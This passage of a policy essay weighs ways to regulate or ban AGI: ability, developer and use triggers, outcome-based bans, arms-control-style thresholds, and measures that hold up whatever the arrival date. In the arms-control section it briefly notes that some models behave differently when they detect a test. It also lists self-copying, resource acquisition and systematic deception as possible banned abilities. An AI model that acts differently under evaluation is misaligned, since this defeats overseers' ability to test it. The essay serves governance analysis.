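The obvious answer is to test for the ability itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do this in their safety frameworks, which, according to Sarma and colleagues, apply stricter precautions when a model shows specific dangerous abilities. Anthropic's framework also treats the ability to do AI research autonomously, one of the main worries about AGI and something a company can test for, as a reason for more protection.

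But the company writes the framework, runs the tests and can revise the rules. A developer without a framework has no such trigger. Few governments have set triggers of their own. Of the 127 prohibitions in the survey, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 concern an ability and 13 concern a harmful result. None concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and none sets a level of ability at which it takes effect.

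Many governments could find out that the invented model was dangerous and still be unable to do anything about it. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar testing body, but only the EU's can act on its findings. Britain's could discover the model's hacking ability and publish a report, but could not order the developer to change anything.

#### Triggers based on the developer

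A government could instead regulate companies that spend large sums on AI or have already trained a frontier model, and apply its rules to everything they build. This would cover small models distilled from large ones, models a company never releases, and systems made of many parts. It would also exempt small companies that train an unremarkable model with a lot of compute.

California's SB 53 places its duties on developers, but it still depends on a compute threshold that the invented model is far below. A rule based purely on the developer would cover the model if OpenAI had built it, but not if a ten-person startup had. As the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, a startup becomes more likely to build such a model.

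#### The case for regulating uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulating general-purpose models as such is usually a mistake. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and these uses raise different problems. They share only technical facts about the model, such as its size, which are poor guides to harm. Rules for the model therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The paper recommends regulating uses and effects, and relying only sparingly on technical measures such as compute.

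The argument works well for hiring, lending and legal advice, where the user is a business that a regulator can inspect. It works less well for the invented model, because criminals won't tell a regulator how they use it. Hacking is already illegal, so a rule on use would add little, and police could enforce it only after an attack. Schwab and colleagues make the general point that officials can test for an ability before release, but can enforce rules about uses only after someone has broken them.

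Wang and colleagues also doubt that tests of general abilities predict what happens in practice. This is a serious problem for qualities such as good judgment, but less serious for hacking, because an attack on a test system either succeeds or fails. The paper's other advice, to look at everything that stands between a model and the harm, is useful for hacking, because a hospital that fixes its software quickly is safer whichever model the attacker uses.

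A combination of triggers could catch the invented model reliably and early, though no single trigger does. A low compute threshold could determine which models need a quick test for dangerous abilities, and the results could determine which developers face stricter duties. The model has 60 times the compute that the Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model, so a test required at that level would have caught it. The drawback is that many developers of harmless models would also have to run the test.

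### Bans that define AGI by its result

Some campaigners want to ban AGI or superintelligence rather than regulate it, which makes the definition even more important. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to proposals that define the forbidden system as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A law has to apply before the harm, but nobody could prove that a system met this definition until the extinction had happened.

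Taken literally, the objection goes too far, because a ban on AI that *could* cause extinction is about risk, which people can judge in advance, as they do when they license a nuclear power station. But experts disagree enormously about this risk, so a company could always find someone to testify that its system was safe, and a judge would have no accepted way to decide. A ban on superintelligence defined by ability has a similar weakness, since testers can't confirm that a machine far exceeds the best humans until someone has built it.

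In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, an earlier post, the lawyer argues that a vague definition of AGI would matter more than the vague terms courts apply all the time, because society can survive a mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Companies would also exploit the vagueness, much as multinationals avoid tax without breaking the law, especially if the penalty were a fine they could treat as a business expense. The EU AI Act's existing bans on practices such as social scoring show another gap, since they cover selling and using such systems but not developing them.

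Drafters can instead ban specific steps toward the danger. Arms control often works this way, with agreements and inspectors using exact figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. For AI, the steps might be the ability to copy itself without help, acquire money and computers on a large scale, or deceive people systematically. The law already punishes some dangerous conditions before any harm occurs. For example, European companies can be fined for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data.

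The comparison with arms control has limits. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but the result of an AI test depends on the software around the model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Inspectors also use the figures for plutonium and uranium to judge how much missing material would be enough for a bomb, not as bans. Exact wording creates loopholes too, as "in orbit" did. A workable ban would probably need both precise tests and an authority that could forbid a plainly dangerous system even if it passed them.

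An international agreement would have little national law to build on. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions are rarest for the most severe dangers, and that 56% of prohibitions don't specify who would notice a violation. Absolute bans do worse, with 27 of the 39 specifying no way to detect a violation.

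### What to do without knowing the date

Some measures are useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050. Examples from Sarma and colleagues include government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, continuous tracking of what those systems can do, and forums where countries can coordinate. These are already useful for today's models, so starting early wastes little.

A duty to report serious incidents belongs in the same group. Half of the jurisdictions surveyed have no reporting duty of their own, and outside the EU, none places a binding duty on developers to report serious AI incidents. No jurisdiction surveyed has a binding rule on near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn. Governments could also empower their existing testing bodies to demand changes. None of these measures requires a definition of AGI or an international agreement.

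The case for strict limits on developing or releasing advanced models depends more on when AGI will arrive. A license requirement could prevent a disaster if AGI is two years away, but if it is 25 years away, the requirement might mostly protect large companies from smaller competitors, hold back openly available models and slow the use of AI for defense against hackers. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security measures assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be worse than building testing capacity too early. This argument is convincing for testing, which is fairly cheap, but less so for a broad ban. They also suggest basing security measures on abilities that systems have already shown, which reduces the need to guess a date.

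A government can wait for evidence of job losses before it pays for mass retraining or higher unemployment benefits, but it may need years to pass the laws and set up the offices that would deliver them. If this preparation takes five years and AGI could replace many workers by 2033, it has to start by 2028, long before the job losses would show up in the statistics. If AGI arrives in 2028, it is already too late to prepare these programs, and only simpler measures such as cash payments would be ready.

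The date also affects how often governments need to check AI progress. A yearly report is enough if AGI is decades away, but too infrequent if it could arrive in the late 2020s. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume a distant AGI should reconsider if AI automates more than half of AI research. AI companies hold most of the data that would show this, so a government that wants to use that warning sign first needs a law or an agreement giving it access.
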